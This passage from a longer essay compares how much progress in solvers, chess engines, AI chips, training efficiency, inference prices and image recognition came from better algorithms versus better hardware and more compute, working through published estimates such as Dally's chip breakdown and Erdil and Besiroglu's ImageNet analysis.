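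The memory limit and the use of one core at a time hold back the new computer, which understates the gains from hardware. Other choices understate the gains from algorithms. The old solvers already included clause learning, the big advance of the late 1990s, in which a solver that reaches a contradiction records the cause and avoids repeating it. SATO, an older-style solver from 2000, solved only 15 problems on the old computer and 19 on the new one, so a comparison that started from solvers of that kind would have credited algorithms with much more. The new solvers also solved nearly all 200 problems on the new computer, which hides any further advantage they had.

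### Most algorithm families don't look like solvers

LP, MIP and SAT are important commercially or scientifically and have attracted decades of work. To find out how typical they are, Sherry and Thompson took 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and traced their improvement through more than 1,100 research papers. A family is a set of algorithms for the same problem, such as sorting a list. Around half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, mostly because researchers had replaced an algorithm whose running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

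Size changes the comparison with hardware a great deal:

| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

A better algorithm usually changes how the number of steps grows with the number of items, n. Replacing a method that needs n² steps with one that needs n log₂ n reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 33 million for a billion. Doubling a chip's speed halves the running time at either size. For the median algorithm family in this dataset, gains from better algorithms exceed gains from hardware only at about a trillion items.

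Sherry and Thompson count an improvement only if it lowers the number of steps in the worst case. This lets them compare very different problems, but it misses much of the progress in solvers. Clause learning, for example, made SAT solvers much better on practical problems without removing the exponential worst case. Some algorithm families in the stagnant half may therefore have improved in practice. Others can't improve further by this measure, since researchers have already reached the theoretical minimum growth in steps for about half of the problems.

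One way past that minimum is to accept an approximate answer. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, examined 118 problems and found that approximation had brought significant theoretical speedups for only about a fifth. Where it does help, the speedup can be very large. Finding the shortest route through one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, whereas an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. The gains were nearly always either negligible or enormous, so the average over a few well-known successes is a poor predictor of the gain on another problem.

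### Chess and the other domains

Grace looked at SAT, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. The evidence is uneven. For factoring, Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware, and the physics examples came from a report written to argue for more simulation funding. SAT solvers improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year on competition problems set in advance, but much faster in surveys whose problems were chosen afterwards.

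Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Grace's noisy data are consistent with hardware accounting for about half. Elo rates players by their results against each other, and each doubling of a chess program's speed adds a roughly constant number of points, so the scale is already roughly logarithmic in speed. Ege Erdil, co-author of the computer vision study discussed earlier, gives a partial cross-run of old and new software on old and new hardware. On a home computer from 1997, the software of the time reached about 2,500, and Stockfish 8 would have reached about 3,000. On hardware from 2015, Stockfish 8 reaches about 3,400. Software therefore adds 500 points and hardware then adds 400, but without a figure for the 1997 software on the 2015 hardware, the gains can't be calculated in the opposite order.

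### Why would the two grow at similar rates?

Erdil has proposed an economic explanation for the rough parity. Suppose that performance is the product of several factors, such as computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and that each factor F grows according to

growth rate of F = θ × I^λ / F^β

where I is spending on improving it and θ is a constant. A larger β means that improvements become harder to find more quickly as F rises. A smaller λ means that extra spending at any one time brings less. For F to grow at a steady rate, spending has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which gives

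growth rate of F = (λ/β) × growth rate of I

If developers divide a growing budget between the factors as efficiently as possible, spending on each eventually grows at the same rate. The factors then grow at different rates only if their returns on investment, λ/β, differ. Simply accumulating chips has a return of 1, because the stock grows in proportion to spending. If the factors contribute equally, research on algorithms would also have a return of about 1.

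The model shows what parity would imply, but it doesn't explain why the return on research should be near 1, and Erdil says there is no good reason to expect this in advance. The model also fits solvers badly, because solver companies don't decide how much the world spends on better processors. Erdil warns that hardware progress from outside a field needs separate treatment. The model's assumption is more plausible for AI labs, which choose between buying chips and hiring researchers.

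Hardware might also drive progress in algorithms, by letting researchers try ideas that used to be too slow. In one example from Bixby's history, a MIP solver in the 1960s kept its data on tape, which forced it to search in a very inefficient order, and the next generation of computers made better methods practical. But the jump in 1998 came from implementing theory that had been available for years.

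The roughly even split between hardware and algorithms may also need little explanation. People tend to study fields where algorithms have visibly improved, and the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson found stagnant rarely appear in such comparisons. Log shares also make large differences between speedups look smaller. Against the same 20-fold hardware gain, algorithmic speedups of 9-fold and 50-fold have shares of 42 and 57 percent. "About half" is a fair summary of the best-studied solvers, but it is weak evidence for a general law.

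### What carries over to trained models

Hardware progress means faster processors in the solver comparison, but more training compute in the language model comparison. Koch and colleagues measured a 20-fold gain in processor speed over about two decades, or 16 percent a year. Training compute for leading language models has grown about five-fold a year, mostly because developers spent more. If algorithms for language models had improved at the 22 percent a year that Koch and colleagues found for MIP, they would account for only 11 percent of the combined gain on a log scale. The equal contributions of algorithms and chips in solvers are therefore no reason to expect algorithms and training compute to contribute equally in language models.

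Progress in solvers is also easier to measure, because two solvers that both prove they have found the best answer differ only in time and memory, while language models differ in the quality of their answers. Li and colleagues note that a neural network with a fixed amount of computation can only approximate many functions, often with no guarantee on the size of the error. Most solvers don't learn from a training set, so these studies don't measure the effects of better data or post-training.

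Speedups in deep learning also depend on problem size, and they are also hard to measure when the old method never reaches the new method's result. Old and new methods can be run on both old and new hardware, as with solvers, but a SAT run lasts 15 minutes and a large training run lasts months, so most such experiments use small budgets and extrapolate. This can be risky, because in Sherry and Thompson's figures the share of algorithm families that improved faster than hardware more than doubles between a thousand items and a billion.

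## How much came from better chips and from running them better

Most of the growth in training compute came from bigger budgets. Epoch AI reports that training compute for the leading language models grew 5-fold a year, while chip price-performance improved 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. On a log scale, the 49 percent gain accounts for only 25 percent of the growth in compute.

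Epoch AI has also published lower figures for both trends, with compute growing 4.2-fold a year since 2018 and price-performance improving 30 percent a year. Depending on which figures are used, better chips account for between 16 and 28 percent of the growth in compute.

Epoch AI attributes 40 percent of the growth in training compute since 2018 to using more chips, 33 percent to longer runs and 27 percent to faster chips. This breakdown leaves out higher utilization, which would account for about 7 percent. If runs stop getting longer, the number of chips would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year, instead of 1.7-fold, to keep compute growing at the same rate.

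Part of the 27 percent attributed to faster chips also reflects higher spending, because faster chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 and costs 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold.

The 49 percent figure covers a period in which price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figure also depends on which profit margins the chip prices include. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin.

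Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations by using numbers half as long shows no gain. This measure excludes the gain from shorter numbers, the largest single source of Nvidia's speedup.

### What made the chips faster

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken the company's progress down factor by factor. His *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) explains a 1,000-fold gain over ten years, and his *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends the account to a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years.

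| Source of the gain | Ten years | Twelve years | Log share over twelve years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| Larger chips | – | 2× | 8% |

Nvidia's 2012 chip did its deep learning arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and the 2024 chip can use 4-bit ones. Shorter numbers take much less work to multiply because a multiplication circuit, like long multiplication, multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter, as Dally explained in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

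The next factor comes from doing more arithmetic per instruction. Fetching and decoding an instruction, along with the numbers it needs, takes about 30 picojoules of energy, while a single multiply-and-add takes 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia introduced matrix units called tensor cores, in which one instruction multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to a third. These 128 operations use about 110 picojoules, and the overhead is still about 30.

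Smaller transistors, the traditional source of faster computers, contributed only a factor of 3. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, which helps if developers first set half of a network's weights to zero in a regular pattern. Dally admits that the last factor of 2 is something of a cheat, because it comes from joining two of the largest possible chips and selling them as one.

Dally's total is for the peak speed of one chip running a trained model, so it overstates the gain for training. The H100, the chip behind the 1,000-fold figure, reaches 4,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and sparsity. With 16-bit numbers and no sparsity, which is more common in training, it reaches about 1,000 trillion, or about 250 times the 2012 chip's 3.94 trillion.

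The breakdown also leaves out price, power, memory and networking. Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the twelve years, a quarter of the gain in speed, so each chip uses about four times as much power at its peak. Merritt notes in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, that faster connections between chips add to the gain. Memory and networking can matter a great deal when models are in use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

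Some of the gain that Dally's breakdown credits entirely to the chip also required new methods. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so Nvidia's format gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale and cuts off extreme values. Dally estimates that choosing the cut-off well makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

These choices change the split between hardware and spending. In the 2026 talk, Dally divides a 10-million-fold rise in training compute since AlexNet into 5,000-fold from faster chips and 2,000-fold from using more of them. On a log scale, faster chips then account for 53 percent of the rise, about twice Epoch AI's figure. The two estimates cover different years, and Dally also applies an inference speedup to training and ignores the length of training runs. Replacing the 5,000-fold speedup with the 250-fold gain lowers the chips' share to 34 percent and leaves a factor of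 40,000 for more chips and longer runs.

### Running the same calculation faster

A chip reaches its peak speed only if numbers arrive as fast as it can multiply them. Moving numbers also takes far more energy than multiplying them. By the estimates in Dally's 2023 slides, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, while reading one from main memory takes 640. Engineers therefore try to do as much work as possible on each number while it is on the chip.

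One way to run chips better is kernel fusion. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip. A simple version of a network layer might use one kernel to multiply two matrices, another to add a constant to each result and a third to set negative results to zero. Each kernel reads its input from main memory and writes its output back. A fused kernel does all three steps in one pass, so it does the same arithmetic but reads and writes main memory far less often.

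FlashAttention applies this idea to attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. A text of 8,000 tokens produces a table of 64 million scores, and a model makes many such tables. The standard method writes the table to main memory, reads it back to convert each row into weights that add up to 1, and then reads the weights to combine the tokens. The conversion divides each entry by its row's total, which FlashAttention can calculate without holding the whole row at once. It works through the table in small blocks, keeps a running total for each row and corrects its earlier results as the total changes, so it never stores the full table. During training it recalculates the blocks when it needs them again. This adds slightly more arithmetic, but FlashAttention still finishes sooner because it moves less data to and from main memory.

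The speedup for a whole training run is smaller than for attention alone. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cites a 3-fold speedup for some training setups, but a reader replied that this figure applies to the attention step. If attention takes 30 percent of the running time, tripling its speed makes the whole run only 1.25 times as fast.

Large runs also have to divide the work among many chips. According to Dally, a single copy of GPT-4's parameters takes up 20 of them. Labs combine several methods:

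- **Data parallelism** gives copies of the model different examples, and the copies then exchange their weight updates.
- **Tensor parallelism** cuts each large matrix into strips, so that several chips share one multiplication and then combine their results.
- **Pipeline parallelism** puts different layers on different chips, which pass their results down the line.

All of this adds communication, which lowers utilization. Another reader of Byrnes's essay collected utilization figures from well-known systems:

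| System | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,000 | 46% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 16,000 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4, 2025 | 32,000 | 39% |

Utilization barely improved, but engineers kept it near 40 percent while scaling from one chip to 32,000. Without that work, much of the extra hardware would have sat idle. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach describes much of this kind of improvement as "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing".

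Systems efficiency can improve only so far. Utilization cannot exceed 100 percent, so a run at 40 percent can gain at most a factor of 2.5, which equals about seven months of growth in training compute at the current rate. Gains from lower numerical precision are also limited, because each number needs at least one bit.

Byrnes guesses that optimization might speed up a careless early implementation 20-fold and a more mature one perhaps 3-fold, though some readers thought the 20-fold figure far too high. New chips then require more tuning. Dally reports that six months of tuning made the same H100s 2.5 to 3 times faster on MLPerf, an industry benchmark. There may be little left to gain when the starting code is already good. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, Gundlach attributes only about a 1.1-fold speedup to improvements other than using fewer FLOP.

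### Do labs count some gains twice?

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI labs regularly find "compute multipliers", changes that give the same result for less money. Most improve efficiency about 1.2-fold, some 2-fold and a few 10-fold, and Amodei guessed that together they now improve it about 4-fold a year. Byrnes takes this to imply an improvement of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, which is hard to reconcile with the known improvements to transformers. Byrnes suspects that some of the multipliers are already part of the growth in compute.

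Suppose a lab uses 60 percent of its chips' peak speed. It then buys four times as many chips, but communication problems reduce utilization to 40 percent, so its training compute grows only 2.7-fold. When its engineers fix the problems and bring utilization back to 60 percent, compute rises another 1.5-fold, for a total gain of 4-fold. Multiplying that total by 1.5 would count the repair twice and overstate the gain as 6-fold.

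Byrnes's other example is a new chip that supports shorter numbers. Engineers adapt the training method to them and cut costs by a factor of 1.3. If the figure for the chip's peak speed already includes the faster arithmetic, listing the 1.3 as algorithmic progress counts it twice. Dally's breakdown includes the gain from shorter numbers, but Epoch AI's 49 percent excludes it, so the 1.3 would be left out there unless it were listed as algorithmic progress.

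The charge is plausible but unproven, because Anthropic hasn't published a list of its multipliers. Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models. Some readers objected that Amodei gave 4-fold as the current rate, not as an average over seven years.

Amodei treats new hardware as having the same effect as a compute multiplier, and says that an older estimate of 1.68-fold a year "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account". His guess of 4-fold may therefore include both. If so, multiplying it by the 5-fold growth in training compute, to get 20-fold growth in effective compute a year, would count better chips twice. Dividing out a 1.49-fold gain in price-performance lowers the 20-fold figure to about 13-fold.

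### The cost of reproducing GPT-2

The falling cost of training GPT-2, a language model, shows the combined effect of these factors. OpenAI trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reproduced its performance for $672 in 2024 and $73 in January 2026. The usual figure for the original is $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. His *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* takes these details from a Reddit thread and an online description of the model, so the original cost is uncertain.

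Gundlach starts from about $50,000 and divides the fall to $672 into a 10-fold improvement in hardware per dollar, a 3-fold reduction in FLOP and a remainder for systems efficiency. The reduction in FLOP came from better text and from no longer training on the same text many times over. Gundlach gives the remainder as 2.25, but the rounded factors in the post give

50,000 / (10 × 3 × 672) = 2.5

The 2.25 comes from using the post's appendix figure of 11 for hardware. A bigger problem is that the 11 is based on a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which requires either sparsity or 8-bit numbers. The ordinary 16-bit peak is about half that.

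| Assumptions | Total fall | Hardware | Fewer FLOP | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach's rounded factors | 74× | 10× | 3× | 2.5× |
| Gundlach's appendix | 74× | 11× | 3× | 2.25× |
| Ordinary 16-bit peak | 74× | 5.5× | 3× | 4.5× |
| Ordinary 16-bit peak, starting from $43,000 | 64× | 5.5× | 3× | 3.9× |

A 5.5-fold gain over five years is about 1.4-fold a year, which also fits Epoch AI's price-performance trends better than an 11-fold gain does. Lowering the hardware gain from 11-fold to 5.5-fold nearly doubles the gain left to explain by other factors, and reduces hardware's share of the total gain, measured on a log scale, from 53 to 40 percent.

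A remainder of about 4 implies a low but possible utilization in 2019. Karpathy's estimate that GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens implies about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (6 × 1.5 billion × 100 billion). The hardware could have done about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in the time, so utilization would have been only 11 percent, compared with about 39 percent for the 2024 run. The 100 billion tokens assume about 10 passes through the training text, and published guesses range from 12 to 100. At 20 passes, utilization in 2019 would have been 22 percent, the saving in FLOP would be twice as large, and the remainder would be half as large. The evidence supports the product of the saving and the remainder much better than it supports either number.

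Byrnes offers a rough split of the roughly 600-fold fall from $43,000 to $73:

| Factor | Size | Log share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% | Epoch AI's 30 percent a year for seven years |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% | Guess |
| Systems optimizations | 2.5× | 14% | Guess |
| Better data | 8× | 33% | Guess |

Rental prices support the hardware factor. Karpathy paid about $3 an hour for each H100. At that price, an H100's ordinary 16-bit peak gives 6.3 times as much computing per dollar as the TPUs did in 2019. That leaves a factor of about 100 for everything else. Byrnes presents the division of that 100 as one plausible possibility, and the prices alone don't rule out a very different one.

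The cost fell from $672 to $73 on the same type of chip, the H100. Its rental price fell only slightly, from about $3.44 to $3 an hour, so better software and data produced roughly an 8-fold saving in less than two years. But the 2024 model had to match GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The 2026 model had to beat GPT-2 on CORE, which combines 22 evaluations, according to a note by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. A method can improve one of these scores more than the other, so the 8-fold figure is approximate.

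### Why models became cheaper to run

The price of running models has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compared what it cost to run benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and November 2025, focusing on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

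To separate out competition, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Rival hosts should keep the markup on these small, so a faster fall among all models than among open ones suggests shrinking profit margins. They then divided by the improvement in hardware. The results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and for a set of competition maths problems modelled on the AIME exam were:

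| Yearly factor | Science questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Remainder | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The hardware factor contains a small error. Epoch AI had found that performance per dollar rose 30 percent a year, so Gundlach and colleagues should have divided by 1.3. They divided by 1.43, which would be right if prices had fallen 30 percent a year. Using 1.3 raises the remainder to about 3.5, while using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 instead lowers it to 3.1.

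The choice of models matters far more. Including all open-weight models gives a remainder of 1.9 for maths and 0.85 for science, which would mean no progress on the science questions. The restricted sample makes sense for buyers looking for the best deal, but it doesn't represent the typical model. Its confidence intervals are also wide, at 1.4 to 7.9 for maths and 1.5 to 6.8 for science.

Gundlach and colleagues call the remainder algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation. Byrnes accepts the 3-fold estimate but thinks distillation explains most of it. A lab that distills this year's best model might need a 100-billion-parameter model to reach some score. Next year, with a better model to distill, it might need only 40 billion parameters, and the smaller model would cost much less to run.

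One reader objected that distillation should bring a one-time jump in efficiency, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this improvement is enough to keep prices falling, because each better teacher model lets a smaller model reach the old score. The reader largely agreed for student models of a fixed size.

If Byrnes is right, part of the 3-fold yearly fall in prices comes from spending on training, since the price of running a small model doesn't reflect the compute used to train its teacher. Freezing training budgets would then slow the fall, even if research on algorithms continued. Byrnes doesn't measure how much of the fall distillation explains, and the price data can't show it because they don't separate distilled models from the rest.

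## The view that algorithms mattered about as much as compute: image recognition

The best evidence for this view comes from ImageNet, because researchers have used the same test for more than a decade. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on the same 1.2 million examples. A system's top-5 error is the percentage of test photographs for which none of its five best guesses is correct. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winners' top-5 error as 28.2 percent in 2010, 16.4 percent in 2012, when AlexNet won, and 2.25 percent in 2017. A trained person's top-5 error is about 5 percent. Because the training photographs stayed the same, the improvement must have come from compute and algorithms rather than more data.

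### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much training 15 later networks needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1 percent. All of them were convolutional networks (ConvNets), which slide small pattern detectors across an image. AlexNet took 90 epochs, or passes through the training set, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-B0, published in 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, which gives a saving of

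(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) = 44

The compute needed to match AlexNet therefore halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have brought only an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

| Network | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
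| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

Hernandez and Brown credit several inventions, including batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, and residual connections, which let information skip layers. They didn't measure each invention's contribution separately.

The figure of 44 depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) smoothly instead of in sudden steps often raised a later network's measured saving by a factor of 2 to 4.

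The compute needed to match AlexNet is also a poor measure of what the newer networks were built to do. ResNet-50, one of the most influential designs of the decade, reaches AlexNet's accuracy with only 2.2 times less compute, and VGG-11 needs 1.4 times more, but both go on to reach accuracies that AlexNet never does. Hernandez and Brown think their method understates algorithmic progress because it leaves out most capability gains.

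They estimate that algorithms contributed more than improvements in chips but less than the total growth in training compute. Compute for the largest AI experiments grew an estimated 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, mostly through higher spending, while algorithms brought a 25-fold gain. On a log scale, algorithms account for 20 percent of the resulting growth in effective compute.

### A formula fitted to 124 networks

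Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing one accuracy level by fitting a formula to the published results of 124 networks. It predicts top-1 accuracy, the percentage of photographs for which the network's first guess is right:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Compute and the number of images are in multiples of AlexNet's. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For AlexNet, the two factors are 0.71 and 0.86, which multiply to 61 percent, close to its actual accuracy of about 63 percent.

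Because the formula multiplies the factors, a shortage of data limits what compute can do. With the methods of 2012 and only ImageNet's photographs, accuracy could not exceed 86 percent with any amount of compute. Just below such a limit, a small improvement in methods can replace an enormous amount of compute, which it doesn't do at lower accuracy levels.

This is why the halving time varies about tenfold between 60 and 88 percent accuracy. But it is still 6.7 months at 80 percent and 5.4 months at 84 percent, so nearly all of the variation comes from between 84 and 88 percent. Hernandez and Brown also checked a harder target, ResNet-50's accuracy, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet's accuracy. The objection is fairly weak except for results near the limit of what a method can do, where it is serious.

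Across all accuracy levels, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Halving every nine months amounts to a gain of about 650-fold over seven years, but the gain would be 10-fold at 25 months and 2-million-fold at 4 months. The 44-fold gain from retraining is well inside that range.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. That can't be the main reason, because their own estimate for an even easier target, 60 percent accuracy, is 7.7 months. They also suggest that the retrained old networks benefited from faster software libraries. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, which a faster library doesn't change. Faster libraries could have affected Erdil and Besiroglu's own data, because they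 estimated some networks' compute from training time, often assuming 30 percent utilization. If utilization was higher in later years, those networks used more compute than estimated, and the difference would be counted as algorithmic progress.

### Why the algorithmic share falls

Erdil and Besiroglu then compared pairs of networks and used Shapley values to divide up the gain in accuracy within each pair. The ViT models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens.

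| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI summarizes the results as roughly 45 percent algorithms, 45 percent compute and 10 percent data.

The algorithmic share is smaller for later networks because their developers had much more compute and trained on far larger image collections. The smaller share doesn't show that researchers were running out of ideas, because the formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year. Under that assumption, their share can fall only if the other inputs grow faster. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too little data to detect a change.

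The formula also distinguishes algorithmic progress that saves compute from progress that saves data. A year of progress was equivalent to about 101 percent more compute but only 38 percent more images, and the confidence interval for images runs from −47 to 134 percent. In the comparison of AlexNet with ResNet-50, compute-saving methods account for 60 percent of the gain and data-saving methods for 5 percent.

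The finding that algorithms saved little data seems to conflict with the retraining results, in which EfficientNet's biggest saving came from needing 22 times fewer epochs. The disagreement is mostly about terms. Hernandez and Brown call that saving "data efficiency", while Erdil and Besiroglu count only the number of different images as data, so they treat showing a network the same images fewer times as a saving in compute. The finding is still weak because the data terms are hard to estimate. Without added assumptions about plausible values, the fit sometimes produced unrealistic ones.

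### Modern training for a network from 1989

In 2022 Karpathy tested old and new methods more directly, by rebuilding a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original training took three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's laptop needed about 90 seconds. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy made substitutes from a later collection of digits, then added modern methods one at a time:

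| Change, added to those above | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None (1989 methods) | 23 | 4.09% |
| A loss function designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a modern optimizer | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifting images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and a simpler activation function | 80 | 1.59% |

The new loss function removed every error on the training images but slightly raised the error on new ones, because the network was memorizing its examples. The largest improvements came from shifting the images and from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both make memorizing harder.

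Training for 80 passes takes about 3.5 times as much compute as training for 23, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe the improvement as a gain without extra compute. Karpathy found that training the original setup for longer helped little, so much of the improvement required both better methods and more compute.

Karpathy also increased the training set to 50,000 images. With the old methods this lowered the error from 4.09 to 2.74 percent, and with the new ones from 1.59 to 1.25 percent. A Shapley calculation from those four results attributes 70 percent of the improvement to methods and 30 percent to data, but both shares include some extra compute because the runs differed in length.

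A small vision transformer with about the same number of parameters and operations couldn't match the ConvNet. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) explains that a ConvNet looks at small neighbourhoods first and uses the same detectors everywhere in the image. These built-in assumptions suit images. A transformer has to learn such regularities from examples, and 7,291 tiny images are too few. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), vision transformers overtake ResNets only as the pretraining dataset grows. The transformer would have looked like a bad idea in 1989, so its contribution to progress can't be separated from the growth in data and compute that made it useful.

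### New architectures or better training?

A paper that introduces a new architecture usually also trains it with newer methods than its older rivals had. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) isolated the effect of training by retraining ResNet-50 without changing its design, which raised its accuracy from 76.1 to 80.4 percent. Their best recipe uses 600 epochs instead of the standard 90, so some of that gain comes from compute. But a shorter recipe, with 100 epochs on smaller images, reaches 78.1 percent with about 57 percent of the standard compute. Better training methods alone therefore account for at least 2 of the 4.3 points.

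Using one recipe for every network doesn't make a comparison fair either. Wightman and colleagues optimized separate 300-epoch recipes for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, and tried both recipes on both networks:

| Network | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network wins with its own recipe. If both use their best one, the transformer leads by only half a point.

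Larger networks show a similar pattern. Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, raised the accuracy of ResNet-200 from 79.0 to 82.2 percent with better training, and to 83.4 percent with two small design changes. Better training thus accounts for about three-quarters of the gain, but the training methods depend heavily on one another. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 lowered accuracy by half a point until the team added methods that keep the network from memorizing the training images. Dropout also lowered accuracy until they reduced another setting that served the same purpose.

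Architecture mattered more in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022). A modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 percent. Design changes, many borrowed from transformers but none using attention, then raised it to 81.4 percent, just ahead of Swin-T, a comparable transformer. Training and architecture each contributed about half of the gain.

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues used much more compute to train ConvNets on about 4 billion labelled images. Their best model reached 90.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet after 110,000 core-hours of pretraining on Google's TPU v4 chips. They estimate that a vision transformer with 90.2 percent accuracy would take 120,000 core-hours on the same chips. They conclude that compute and data matter most once a network is sensibly designed. The result is evidence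 against a large advantage for transformers in vision, but much weaker evidence against the importance of algorithmic progress in general, because their ConvNet drew on nearly a decade of improvements after AlexNet.

Later evidence is mixed. *nnFoundation* (2026) pretrained both kinds of network on three-dimensional medical scans and found that increasing model size clearly helped the transformers but not the ConvNets. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained both kinds in the same way. The transformer no longer did better on deliberately misleading images, but it still did better on images unlike those in its training set. Architecture can evidently matter a lot for some tasks even when it makes little difference to ImageNet accuracy. Architectures also continue to improve in small steps. *ViT-5* (2026) reports consistent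 gains from updating a vision transformer's components while keeping its overall design.

### Higher accuracy with less compute

Perhaps the clearest case for algorithms comes from CIFAR-10, a smaller test with 60,000 tiny images in ten categories. In 2011 the best method reached 80.5 percent accuracy. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a method that reached 94 percent with 26 times fewer FLOP. Because compute fell while accuracy rose, algorithms account for all of the gain, however the shares are calculated. CIFAR-10 is unusually favourable to algorithms, though, because it is small and researchers have spent years optimizing for this exact target.

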